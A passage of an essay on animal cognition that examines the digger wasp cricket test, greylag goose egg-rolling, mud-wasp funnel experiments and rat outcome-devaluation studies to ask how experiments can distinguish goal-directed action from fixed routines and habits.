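He explained both the repetition and the escape by supposing that the wasp's behaviour forms a chain, in which each action normally creates the conditions for the next. If someone moves the caterpillar, the wasp is back at an earlier link. Her internal state determines which actions she can take, and these states form a hierarchy. Some allow many actions, but the state of drawing in a caterpillar is near the bottom and allows only a few. If this is right, the cricket test is done at a point where her behaviour is unusually fixed, so we should not expect the rest of her behaviour to be as rigid.

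Walter Teschner (1959) thought Baerends had overstated how fixed the behavior was. He confirmed the maximum of twenty rounds for Baerends's species, but the related *Ammophila sabulosa* never went beyond three or four. He also tested one wasp of another species, *Podalonia affinis*, which repeated the visit fifteen times. Then she came up so fast that she seized her prey before he could move it, which ended the experiment.

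Some of Teschner's wasps nested on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide down by themselves, creating the same situation as the cricket test. Wasp number 91 brought her caterpillar up to a nest on a steep slope six times, and each time failed to grab it quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, she held it by the middle instead of the front end and dragged it up until it lay above the opening. Then she turned while slowing its slide with her legs, and pulled it in. Teschner took this to show that some wasps can develop new methods when the usual one fails. This is only one observation, though, and the wasp may have used the method before.

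Jane Brockmann (1985) ran the most thorough version of the test, as part of a five-year study of *Sphex ichneumoneus*, the species the Peckhams had studied. For each of 31 wasps, she marked sixteen positions at distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, in four directions. One of these was the place where the wasp had left her prey. Brockmann put the prey in the other fifteen positions in random order, one for each visit, then returned it to the normal place.

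Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop by drawing the prey in from another position. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons. When Brockmann tested fourteen wasps again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

When the prey was back in its normal place at the end, the wasps always drew it in. This suggests that they kept repeating the visit because the prey was out of place rather than because someone had handled it. The positions were tested in random order, so it is also unlikely that the ten wasps stopped repeating the visit because the prey was easier to bring in from the later positions. Brockmann chose the limit of fifteen rounds, so the twelve persistent wasps might have stopped at the sixteenth or gone on to the fortieth.

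| Observer | Wasps | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre (1879) | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | Repeated without change, one of them forty times |
| Fabre (1879) | *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | Began dragging prey straight in after two or three rounds |
| Peckhams (1900) | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, one wasp | Broke the loop after about four to seven rounds |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila pubescens* | Repeated up to twenty times, then broke the loop |
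| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Repeated three or four times at most |
| Teschner (1959) | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | Repeated fifteen times, then escaped |
| Brockmann (1985) | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | Twelve repeated all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, nine did neither |

Some of this variation is between species, but Fabre found it between colonies of one species, and Brockmann found it between individuals. Wooldridge's version, in which the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in, is therefore false. But it would also be wrong to say that wasps in general soon give up the routine. Keijzer's remark that many wasps do so after a few rounds is true of Teschner's *Ammophila sabulosa* and Fabre's second colony, but in Brockmann's much more careful test, the largest group never gave it up.

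### Why go down again?

Repeating the visit looks stupid because it seems to achieve nothing. Biologists have suggested three things it might achieve.

The first is turning round. Some wasps go into the burrow head first, turn inside, and come out head first to take hold of the prey, so the "inspection" also gets them into position to pull. NC State University describes this same routine. To pass the cricket test, such a wasp would have to turn round at the entrance, which would be new behaviour. Teschner complained that older reports do not make clear how the wasps turned, but Fabre does mention that his wasp's head appeared first, which suggests that she had turned inside.

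The need to go inside to turn round cannot be the whole explanation. Some of Teschner's *Ammophila sabulosa* backed out of the burrow and turned round above ground, but they still repeated the visit three or four times, just like those that turned inside. Baerends's wasps also turned above ground, and they repeated the visit up to twenty times.

A second suggestion is that the wasp is checking for intruders. Teschner thought the regular presence of parasites might explain her persistence. The Encyclopedia of Life adds that a wasp may meet another female inside her burrow and have to fight her, which would be dangerous while carrying prey. Fabre had also considered parasites, but the parasitic flies he knew did not enter burrows. They laid their eggs on the cricket, and leaving it outside gave them time to do so. But he once watched a wasp of another kind blocking up a burrow that apparently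 belonged to a Sphex, and the owner would presumably benefit from finding such an intruder before bringing in more food.

An inspection may also miss a parasite. Rosenheim (2021) describes an experiment by Field and Brace on *Ammophila pubescens*, in which mothers did not recognise the newly deposited larvae of a parasitic fly. Once the parasite had been in the nest for a day, long enough to kill the wasp's egg, the mothers recognised that the nest had failed and abandoned it. A quick look just before bringing in the prey would therefore protect poorly against that fly.

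Brockmann preferred a third explanation. Prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it into the burrow backwards, and she thought repositioning the prey and going in again was almost certainly an adaptation to this. She also listed six natural reasons why a wasp might come up to find her prey missing, so the situation is less artificial than Fabre supposed. One could test her explanation by widening the entrance and seeing whether the wasps repeat themselves less.

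### What an inspection can change

Biologists know Baerends better for a different discovery about the same wasps. A female *Ammophila pubescens* feeds her young a few caterpillars at a time and looks after several nests at once. Each nest goes through three phases. In the first, she digs a burrow, brings one caterpillar, lays an egg, closes the burrow, and leaves to work on another nest. In the second, a day or more later, she returns without a caterpillar, looks inside, and later brings one or two. In the third, she again visits without a caterpillar, then brings three or more and closes the nest for good.

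To find out whether the empty-handed visits are inspections, the couple replaced natural burrows with plaster nests that they could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. How much food the mother brought depended on the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left. A single visit could affect what she brought for the rest of that day and even the next, so she must have kept some record of what she had found in that particular nest.

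Not every solitary wasp seems to do this. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* describes a species in which mothers appeared to give each offspring a fixed amount of food and did not check how much was already there.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, studied Baerends's species on two heaths in southern England. They offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at different points in the nesting cycle. Of 25 wasps about to inspect a nest, 22 refused the caterpillar, either ignoring it or throwing it aside. Just after an inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it.

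Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a mother accepts prey depends on what she learns inside the nest. The plaster nests are better evidence for this, because the Baerendses changed the contents and the mother's behaviour changed as a result. Oi and colleagues did not alter what the wasps found, so a fixed sequence in which a wasp becomes ready to take prey whenever she finishes an inspection could produce much the same numbers. Something like this may happen earlier in the cycle, since every wasp that was starting to dig a nest refused a caterpillar, while 30 of 33 that had just finished digging took one and laid an egg on it. The team also measured gene activity in the wasps' brains. Inspecting wasps stood out most, with more activity in genes linked to learning and memory, but the sample included only four of them.

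Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster (2025) studied *Ammophila pubescens* and found that a mother can remember the locations of up to nine nests and feeds her young in order of age, according to the University of Cambridge. When the researchers replaced a caterpillar she had left for a larva with a larger one, she waited longer before bringing that larva more food and started new burrows in the meantime, Cosmos reported. Of 1,293 deliveries, only 1.5 per cent went to another female's nest. She can decide which larva to feed without opening every nest, though she apparently uses a later visit to judge how much food is left, according to Mongabay's *A Mother's Day lesson from a digger wasp* (2026). The University of Exeter reported that mothers sometimes made mistakes, especially when they had more offspring or when a death had changed the feeding order.

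Wasps of this species can keep track of several hidden larvae for days. Yet when Baerends moved a wasp's caterpillar a few inches, she repeated her trip down the empty burrow up to twenty times. Someone who knew only about this repetition would badly underestimate her abilities.

### Taking the prey away

Some later observations make wasps seem even less intelligent than the cricket test does. In the 1920s and 1930s, E. G. Reinhard and J. A. Frisch wrote about great black wasps, *Sphex pensylvanicus*, that nested in the walls of greenhouses in Maryland and hunted katydids, relatives of crickets. They plugged three burrows and returned five days later to find 252 paralysed katydids in a heap below. The wasps had kept hunting, failed to get in, and dropped one katydid after another. Frisch called the heap a monument to the wasps' stupidity and said he never saw a wasp try to recover prey she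 had dropped.

Lechner (2022), in *The Stubborn Tenacity of Female Sphex pensylvanicus*, describes very different behaviour. He watched a colony of the same species behind a retaining wall at his home in Iowa for fifteen years. He saw wasps arrive with prey 161 times, including 91 times when he had blocked the entrance. He managed to take the katydid away 56 times, then held it out towards the wasp. Three wasps flew off at once, and six approached briefly before leaving. The other 47 times, the wasp tried hard to get her katydid back. Typically she landed on his hand, lined up head to head with the katydid, seized it by the antennae and beat her wings until she tore it free. If he had unblocked the entrance by then, she usually flew straight in with it.

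An experimenter stole one wasp's katydid three times. She got it back after each of the first two thefts, even though he carried her to a patio and shook her off. The second time, she climbed his shoe and trouser leg with it to gain height, then flew back to the wall. After the third theft, he shook her off again and she left. Another wasp struggled with a blocked entrance for more than five and a half minutes, flew away with her katydid, and returned about a minute later to try again.

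Lechner's observations differ from the cricket test because he was not testing whether a wasp would skip an inspection. They show that a wasp can go after lost prey in a very unusual place, such as between a man's fingers. They do not show that the species is good at giving up a failed method, because his wasps sometimes returned to an entrance that was still blocked. Lechner cannot explain why the Maryland wasps behaved so differently. He suggests that if he had blocked the entrances and left for five days, he might have found a heap of katydids too.

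### Why the story has lasted

Keijzer concludes that the familiar version gives a misleadingly one-sided picture of wasps. The results were mixed from the beginning, and none of the scientists who studied the question over the following century would call wasp behaviour completely fixed or completely variable. Even if some wasps get stuck in this routine, that is not evidence that insect behaviour is rigid in general.

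He offers two hypotheses about why people keep telling the story anyway. One is that neither side in an old argument about the mind has much reason to check it, because both find it useful. Dualists, who think the mind is not physical, can use it as Fabre did, to show that insects have only instinct and are quite unlike us. Materialists can use it as Wooldridge and Dennett did, to argue that if behaviour that looks thoughtful is mechanical in a wasp, human thought may be mechanical too, only more complicated.

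The other hypothesis is psychological. People decide very quickly, and without thinking, whether something they see is an agent. In a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, displays that normally seem alive stopped seeming so when viewers could start them at will. Keijzer suggests that the story has a similar effect. The wasp seems to be an agent until a man with a cricket gains complete control over what she does, and then she suddenly seems to be a machine. This would explain why the story feels like a revelation, but Keijzer says the idea still needs testing.

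The story may have spread largely because people copied Wooldridge, who had left out the exceptions. But ignorance does not explain every case. In 2007, the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used the wasp as an example of a rigid behavioural programme, while admitting in a footnote that the description might be wrong. They kept it because they thought the general idea was clear enough. That is a fair defence if the wasp only illustrates what rigid behaviour would be like, since an imaginary wasp would do just as well, but it does not justify using the example as evidence of how real wasps behave.

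## Does rigid behaviour show that an animal has no goal?

Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back to her burrow. She had a goal in the weakest sense, because her behaviour kept restoring the same condition, a cricket at the entrance. If a window is left open, a thermostat may keep the boiler running all night without warming the room, but it is still regulating the temperature. The wasp's repetition can therefore show, at most, that she lacks a represented goal or a want.

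People are quick to infer from a failure that an animal's behaviour is mechanical. The psychologist William McDougall thought that animals pursue a purpose in everything they do. Lorenz recalls in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung* (1978) that McDougall credited instinct when insects flew towards light and benefited from it, and accepted a mechanical explanation only when they flew into a flame. But the same mechanism could easily produce both flights, so whether an action turns out well is poor evidence of how the animal produced it.

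To infer from repetition that an animal has no goal, we must assume that an animal with a goal will change its method when the method fails. It will do so only if it can tell that the method is failing, has another one available, and has some reason to expect that one to work better. Merow, in *Wasps on Autopilot*, suggests half-jokingly that an intruder could slip in each time the wasp fetches her cricket, so the fortieth inspection might be as useful as the first. This suggestion doesn't explain why some wasps stop checking after a few rounds, but the repetition alone doesn't refute it.

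### Three models of an animal

Three simple models could each explain much of what animals do. In a *fixed chain*, finishing one act may be enough to start the next, or the animal may first need to sense something, such as a cricket lying at the entrance. Nothing in the chain represents the final result. A *feedback controller* measures some quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. A *planner* represents an outcome and what its possible actions would lead to, and uses both to choose an action.

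Lorenz describes a film of a young orang-utan that seems to be planning. A banana hung out of reach, and a box stood in a far corner of the room. The orang-utan looked back and forth between them, had a tantrum, turned its back and scratched itself. Then it looked from the banana to the floor directly below, and from there to the box. It somersaulted over to the box, and within seconds it pushed the box into place and got the banana. Lorenz thought the orang-utan had tried out the solution in an inner model of the room before moving.

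An animal can also get round an obstacle without a plan. A carp that sees a worm behind a water plant swims round the plant. Lorenz points out that two simple tendencies, to head for the worm and to avoid touching the plant, can produce this route. So neither flexible nor rigid behaviour is enough to prove whether an animal has a represented goal.

The models differ in what they predict when an experimenter interferes:

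| Disturbance | Fixed chain | Feedback controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the object partway through | Finishes the movement | May keep moving for a while, because the target is still unmet | Stops or searches, once it notices |
| Push the object off course | Carries on without correcting | Corrects | Corrects |
| Undo some of the work | Carries on with the next act, unless something it senses triggers the earlier ones again | Restores the target condition | Redoes the work if the outcome still requires it |
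| Do some of the work for the animal | Does it again, unless something it senses triggers a later act | Skips it | Skips it |
| Make the usual method fail while another is within reach | Repeats or gets stuck | Usually keeps trying in the same way | Switches, once it notices |

An animal that corrects a drifting object is doing more than running a fixed chain of responses, but it could be either a controller or a planner. An animal that rebuilds something an experimenter has broken could be running a chain, or it could be a controller or a planner. The best way to tell a planner from the other two is to make the usual method fail while another is available. This test can still mislead, because a planner may not notice the failure, and an animal running a chain may switch methods when one response weakens and another takes over. That could be why some digger wasps skip the inspection.

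### The goose and the missing egg

A greylag goose nests on the ground. If an egg rolls out, she stretches her neck over it, puts the underside of her bill behind it, and rolls it back. In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen set out to separate the pull, in which the head and neck move straight back towards the nest, from the small sideways movements that keep the egg balanced against the bill.

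When the experimenters snatched the egg away after the goose had started rolling it, her bill continued to the nest without it, and she finished by weakly rolling the eggs that were already there. Film of these empty movements showed no sideways balancing. The balancing was also missing when she rolled a small cube, which sat firmly on her bill. But when a slanting bundle of reeds pushed the egg to one side, her bill followed, and she tried to overtake the egg and correct its course.

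Lorenz concluded that touch guides the sideways movements, while the pull is an inherited movement that does not vary in form or force once triggered. He compared such combinations to an ocean liner, whose navigator can set the course and order the engines to stop, reverse or go faster, but cannot change how the eng
parts move together.

A goose that keeps pulling her bill back after the egg has gone is a standard example of a fixed programme, but a feedback controller could produce the same behaviour. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, shows this with a tracking task. The player uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target until, without warning, the mouse stops affecting the cursor. For some time afterwards, both the player and a simulated controller keep making movements that would have kept the cursor on target. The goose may similarly be controlling the pressure of the egg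 against her bill. If so, she keeps pulling after the egg has gone because the pressure has dropped to zero and pulling would normally restore it. Her sideways movements stop because they correct for the egg slipping to one side, and there is no longer an egg to slip.

Lorenz also found that the pull fails if the object is even a little too heavy, although the goose's neck is strong enough to drag a tablecloth and a full teapot off a table. If she were controlling the egg's position, she should pull harder until it moved, but if she were controlling its pressure against her bill, she might not, because a heavy object already presses firmly. The failure is therefore evidence against position control but not against pressure control. Timing the pulls she makes without an egg might help distinguish pressure control from a fixed movement, because a pressure controller should probably draw the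 neck in faster when nothing resists it, while a fixed movement should take its usual time.

The results fit poorly with the idea that a planner controls the pull. A planner should stop once it noticed that the egg was gone, and should use its spare strength on a heavy egg. If an object is too big, the movement jams, and the goose cannot walk backwards to get it into the nest instead. But these results are evidence only about the pull. If a real egg slips away from her, she can go back to the nest, see that the egg is still outside, and start again. Perhaps she wants the egg back and has only one way to get it, or perhaps the sight of an egg outside the nest triggers the movement. Taking the egg away halfway through the pull does not help us decide between these explanations.

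### The wasp that built two funnels

*Paralastor*, an Australian mud wasp, digs a nest hole about 8 centimetres deep and builds a mud funnel over the entrance. She builds a stem about 3 centimetres long, then curves it over until the opening faces almost straight down. Finally, she widens the end and extends the sides downward to make a bell. The funnel takes her about a day.

Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, used these funnels to compare three explanations of how wasps build. In Evans's model, finishing each act starts the next. Thorpe proposed that the wasp compares her work with an inherited image of the finished nest. Smith thought that physical features of the funnel trigger each stage, and that the wasp checks for these features as she works.

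Smith broke the nearly finished funnels of twelve wasps back to earlier stages while the wasps were away collecting mud. All twelve rebuilt them, and one wasp did so seven times without slowing down. He also took nearly complete funnels from other nests and gave them to four wasps that had barely begun their own. Three finished the new funnel as if it were their own. The fourth destroyed it and sealed her nest, probably because Smith had placed the funnel badly and half blocked the entrance. Evans's model cannot easily explain these results, because what the wasps did next depended on the state of the funnel and not on what they had just been doing.

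Smith's height experiments show that the wasps' flexibility stops once they begin the funnel's curve. When four wasps had built stems of about 20 millimetres, Smith buried the lowest 15 millimetres in muddy soil. They built another 20 millimetres, and he buried 15 more. Each finished funnel came within 4 millimetres of the height of the wasp's original one, much as if the wasp were building to a target height. Smith then raised the soil around four other funnels after the wasps had begun the curve. These wasps kept building as before, and the bell hit the ground before they could complete it.

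Once the wasp has begun the curve, the height of the stem seems to stop affecting what she builds. If she had kept checking an image of the whole nest, she should have noticed that the stem was now too short. Perhaps she noticed but could not fix it, because lengthening a curved stem means tearing part of it down. But these wasps can tear funnels down, and every one does so after sealing her nest.

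From then on, the wasp responds to the angle of the opening. Smith tilted the stems of three funnels that had just passed the curve stage, so that their openings faced sideways. The wasps extended the curve until the opening was again about 20 degrees from horizontal, and only then started on the bell. So within a stage, the wasp adjusts how much she builds to reach a target, but the feature she responds to at each stage seems to be fixed.

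In the best-known experiment, Smith made a hole in the neck of each of four almost finished funnels. The wasps examined the damage, went in and out of their nests, and waited, one of them for twenty hours. Then each began to build a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. According to Smith, the hole resembled the one in the ground where funnel building normally begins, so it triggered the same sequence again.

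The wasps that built double funnels failed to plug the hole because they could not reach it properly from inside. To apply mud there, a wasp has to grip the outer rim with her hind legs, and the hole was too far from the rim. She could touch it for only a few seconds before she fell. Four other wasps, whose funnels Smith had damaged before the bell had sides, plugged the same kind of hole with a few pellets. Another wasp, who could brace her legs against the sides of her unusually narrow funnel, did the same.

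Still, a wasp that could plan and wanted to close the hole could have capped it from outside. She can work mud into the right shape, since she makes a thick mud plug when she seals her nest. Instead she starts a new funnel, which is good evidence for Smith's view that the hole triggers building, though a second funnel might also keep intruders out. His model has weaknesses too. To explain why wasps plug some holes, he has to add separate repair routines that particular kinds of damage activate, and he never saw *Paralastor* make the inspections his model requires.

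### Wanting something without being able to get it

If Smith had tested only the four wasps that could not reach the hole, he might have concluded that *Paralastor* cannot repair a neck at all. Similarly, an animal can have a goal but lack the competence to pursue it in an unusual situation.

But this objection could excuse any failure. Someone could say that a thermostat wants the room warm but doesn't know how to shut the window. The objection is convincing only with independent evidence about what the animal can do. For example, the goose has a strong neck, which makes it less plausible that she would pull harder if she could.

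An animal may be able to do each part of a task but unable to combine them. As von Bülow (2004) observes in *Sphexishness and Capability*, we can all drink and breathe easily, but only infants can easily do both at once. Similarly, a digger wasp can drag a cricket to her burrow's entrance and can pull one inside, but she may be unable to do one straight after the other without inspecting the burrow in between. This would make her less capable than she looks, but it wouldn't show that she has no goal.

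Behaviour can also be partly flexible and partly fixed. The goose adjusts how it steers the egg but pulls it in a fixed way. Similarly, a person can compare several routes to work, then walk to the station with much the same leg movements every day, and those fixed movements do not show that the person has no destination. So when researchers find rigidity in one part of a behaviour, they may have found only a routine that the animal uses to reach its goal.

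### The animal's purpose and natural selection's

Smith often saw parasitic wasps try to get into the funnels, but they always failed because the smooth inside gave them no grip. The funnel therefore seems to be *for* keeping parasites out, in the sense that this benefit probably explains why the species builds it. But the builder need not represent parasites, or even a finished funnel. She may respond only to the height of the stem and the angle of its opening.

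Under normal conditions, a wasp that builds by height and angle also protects her young, so watching her build does not show whether she is following height and angle or trying to protect her young. Smith separated the two by raising the soil after the wasp had begun the curve. She kept to her usual sequence even though it drove the bell into the ground. A more direct test would be to give her a funnel of the right shape that parasites could still climb into, and let her find a parasite inside. If she never changed her building in response, we would have little reason to think that she builds to keep parasites out.

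A similar explanation can account for the goose's pull. Natural selection has matched its force to the weight of a goose egg, and heavier objects rarely need to go in the nest. Von Bülow makes a similar point about the digger wasp, whose cricket is moved too rarely, and with too little harm to her, for wasps to have evolved a way to deal with it.

An evolutionary purpose does not rule out a purpose of the animal's own. Hunger presumably evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, but a hungry person still wants to eat. Explaining the usefulness of the wasp's routine by natural selection therefore removes one reason to credit her with a goal, but does not show that she lacks one.

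### Human sphexishness

People get stuck in routines too. Merow was thinking about something else as she pumped soap into her palm. She noticed a dirty paper towel in the basin, moved her hand to a cleaner basin, and pumped out a second, unneeded dose. Changing basins had apparently restarted the routine, much as moving the cricket restarts the wasp's. Merow knew how to wash her hands, and we would not conclude from the extra soap that she did not want them clean.

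Other human cases last much longer. Von Bülow mentions people who keep washing hands that are already clean, or who repeatedly take on too much work. He also describes people who regret a habit, resolve to change, and then repeat it. For some of them, the resolution has become part of the loop. They rely on willpower each time, when a practical change, such as keeping sweets out of the house, might work better.

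Hofstadter called the opposite of sphexishness "antisphexishness", describing it as a general sensitivity to patterns, which includes the ability to break out of loops. Von Bülow points out that not every loop is a problem, since we breathe in and out all day and have no reason to stop. But some creatures are better than others at noticing when repetition has become a mistake, and even people notice only some of their own loops. This suggests a continuum from wasps to humans, which Dennett uses to answer the fear that we are just larger wasps. He thinks our minds are mechanical too, but we can notice and correct so many more of our mistakes that we have the kinds of freedom worth wanting.

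The continuum is a good reason not to expect a sharp line between rigid and flexible creatures, but it measures something closer to intelligence than to having goals. An animal has to keep track of its own behaviour to notice that it is repeating itself, and it might represent the outcome it is pursuing even if it can't keep track in this way.

Von Bülow argues that human and wasp sphexishness differ in an important way. He imagines Otto, who is in love with Anna but too frightened to phone and tell her. Otto fails every time he tries, so in one sense he cannot do it. But he can dial a number and speak, and he would find the call easy if he thought he was rehearsing the scene with an actress. Von Bülow calls this being *technically* capable of something but *practically* incapable of it.

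Von Bülow applies the same distinction to learning. Otto can technically learn from his mistakes, so it is puzzling when he does not. Von Bülow suggests that people's beliefs get in the way. Someone with a phobia avoids the situations that would show them there is little to fear, and someone convinced that others dislike them may read ordinary rudeness as proof. Von Bülow calls human sphexishness interesting and the wasp's boring. He thinks the wasp is not capable of the learning at all. Her internal states do not include one for "cricket back at the entrance, inspection already done", and repetition will not give her one.

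Von Bülow took his example of the wasp from Wooldridge's incomplete version. Some wasps do stop repeating the routine, and the Peckhams' wasp did so repeatedly without seeming to learn from it. Von Bülow's account does not allow for this behaviour.

A person who keeps making the same mistake can still want things, whether they are unable to learn from it or able to but don't. So repetition alone doesn't show that a creature wants nothing. We know that Otto wants to reach Anna from everything else he does, such as picking up the phone and putting it down again. The equivalent evidence for an animal would be that it changes its behaviour when the outcome is no longer worth having, or when its action no longer produces that outcome.

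## How can an experiment tell a goal from a habit?

A hungry rat presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat may press to get the pellet, or the sight of the lever may set off a response that earlier pellets have strengthened. Both explanations predict more pressing, so watching the rat press can't show which is right. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues separated the two explanations by making the food disgusting to the rat while it was away from the lever, then watching what it did when it came back.

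This line of work led to two criteria for goal-directed action. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) states that the action must be sensitive to changes in whether it causes its outcome and to changes in how much that outcome is worth. The animal must act because the action brings about the outcome and because it values the outcome now. A habit, which is a learned response triggered by a situation, meets neither criterion.

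We need both criteria because some responses meet only one. A dog that always hears a bell before meals will salivate at the bell, although salivating does nothing to produce the meal. Smith and Graybiel (2014) explain in *Investigating habits* that these responses, called Pavlovian, tend to weaken when the food loses its value. But they generally persist whether or not they help the animal get the food.

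| Kind of response | Changes when the outcome loses value? | Changes when the response no longer causes the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed action | Yes | Yes |
| Pavlovian response | Usually | Generally not |
| Habit | No | No |

### Spoiling the food

The test of value is called outcome devaluation. In its classic form, it has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
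2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat some of the pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds of this, the rat eats far fewer of them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. These rats feel sick just as often but still like the pellets.

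Adams and Dickinson published the first result of this kind in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the rats that had come to dislike the pellets after getting sick pressed the lever less than the control group did. If pellets had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, the sickness should have made no difference, because it happened when there was no lever to press.

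Step 3 provides no food for the same reason. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat acting purely from habit would press, get something disgusting, and soon learn to stop. We could not tell this new learning from what the rat already knew. When the lever delivers nothing, a rat can press less because the food is spoiled only by using its existing knowledge that pressing brings those pellets and that they are now nasty. The comparison with the control group matters because all the rats gradually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing.

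A less interesting explanation of the 1981 result is that the box might remind the rat of nasty pellets and put it off doing anything there. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe how Adams and Dickinson dealt with this. Their rats got two foods in the box, one earned by pressing and another that arrived whatever they did. Some rats then learned to dislike the earned food, and others learned to dislike the free food. Both groups now had something unpleasant to associate with the box, but the rats that disliked the earned food pressed significantly less.

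Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how much training the rats have had. He devalued the food after some rats had pressed 100 times for it and others 500 times. The rats with 100 presses then pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but those with 500 pressed just as much. An action that began as a way to get food seemed to have become a habit.

### Making the action pointless

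The other criterion is whether the animal knows what its action causes. Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.1, and a second spent waiting brings nothing. The experimenter then starts dropping free pellets into the tray, also with probability 0.1, in every second when the rat does not press. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer changes the chance of getting one (0.1 − 0.1 = 0). This procedure, called *contingency degradation*, gives the rat a reason to stop pressing only if it knows what its pressing causes, and has not merely learned to connect pressing with pellets.

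A harsher version, called an omission schedule, makes the action prevent the outcome. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, placed each of forty hungry chicks in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, so walking towards it widened the gap by the distance walked, and walking away narrowed the gap by the same amount. To eat from a cup 7.6 centimetres in front of it, such a chick had to walk 7.6 centimetres the other way.

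Each chick had a hundred one-minute trials over ten days. The chicks reached the food in 22 per cent of trials when all their visible surroundings moved with the cup, and in 35 per cent when only the cup moved. For the control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they only had to walk further than usual, and they succeeded in 94 and 99 per cent of trials respectively. The failing chicks were not weak or slow, since some ran after the retreating cup so fast that they fell over, and nearly all the failing chicks walked straight to the food once Hershberger switched off the motor.

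Some chicks found the solution for a while. When only the cup moved, they learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked the place where they and the cup would meet. Then they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away again, and they succeeded less often. One chick in the harder condition did much better, getting the food in 54 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck up, looked over the top of the cup and sidestepped until it was level with the tape above it.

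Hershberger took the results to show that a chick approaches things by feedback control. The chick selects something to approach, and its legs then work automatically to make that thing appear larger. When the effect of each step is reversed, each correction increases the error, which produces runaway behaviour. On this reading, the chick may well have food as a goal, but it does not use knowledge of what walking will do to choose whether to walk. Hershberger also mentions earlier reports of runaway behaviour in humans whose feedback had been reversed, and nobody thinks those people lacked goals.

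### Why the tests might reveal beliefs and desires

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson applied these experiments to the philosophical question of when we should explain an animal's behavior by *intentional* states, meaning states that are about something, such as a belief that there is food in the cup. They argued, and restated in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995), that we need experimental evidence that the action comes from a rational interaction between a belief about what it causes and a desire for that outcome. Each of the two criteria tests for one of these states. Making the action pointless should change the belief, and spoiling the food should change the desire. If the action changes appropriately each time, both states probably help to produce it.

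Bennett pointed out that we can always invent a belief and a desire to fit an animal's behaviour, such as climbing a tree. An experimenter can deal with this difficulty by changing one of the two, leaving the other alone, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Heyes and Dickinson distrust observations of animals in their natural surroundings because evolution has made most animals' behaviour suit normal conditions, so even a mindless response will look rational there. Only unusual conditions, such as those in Hershberger's runway, can show the difference between a mindless response and a rational one.

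Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might have been rational. Chasing the cup did sometimes end in food, perhaps on 30 per cent of trials, and that might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching food works. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing a pigeon that had learned that a small light meant food was coming, and that pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The light stopped signalling food, and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon had stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it restarted the pecking.

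The reply works well against the pigeon evidence. It works less clearly against the chick evidence, because the chicks' decline came after they had learned to walk to the tape, and Hershberger attributed that decline to a conflict between two things they wanted to approach.

Heyes and Dickinson also accept that an animal can fail the test for reasons other than a lack of beliefs and desires. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar water, then tested them when they were thirsty instead. The rats changed how hard they worked only if they had already had a chance to drink sugar water and eat pellets while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this could easily have seen no change and concluded that the rats' action had nothing to do with what they wanted.

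Heyes and Dickinson's standard is strict for the honeybees that Carruthers credits with beliefs. They ask how we could know that a bee's inner map is about places, from the bee's own point of view, unless the map controls behaviour that is rational given what it represents.

### Looking ahead or using a stored value

Computer scientists have two ways to build a program that learns from rewards, and the difference resembles the one between goals and habits. A *model-based* program stores what its actions lead to and works out their value when it has to choose. A *model-free* program stores only a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

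Suppose pressing a lever yields a pellet with probability 0.9 and a pellet is worth 1. Both programs value pressing at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 0, so both press. Now suppose the pellets make them ill while they are away from the lever, and the value of a pellet falls to −0.5. The program that looks ahead recalculates 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, which is worse than 0, so it stops pressing. The other program has had no new experience of pressing, so its stored value is still 0.9 and it keeps pressing.

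If the lever still gave pellets during the test, the two programs in this example would soon become impossible to tell apart. Suppose that after each press the model-free program moves its stored value a fifth of the way towards the value of what the press brought. A press that yields a bad pellet nine times in ten is worth −0.45 on average, so the stored value falls from 0.9 to 0.63, then to 0.41, 0.24 and 0.10, and on the fifth press it drops just below zero. From then on, the two programs would behave alike. Similarly, Balleine and Dezfouli report that even rats with extensive training quickly stop pressing if the lever delivers the spoiled food.

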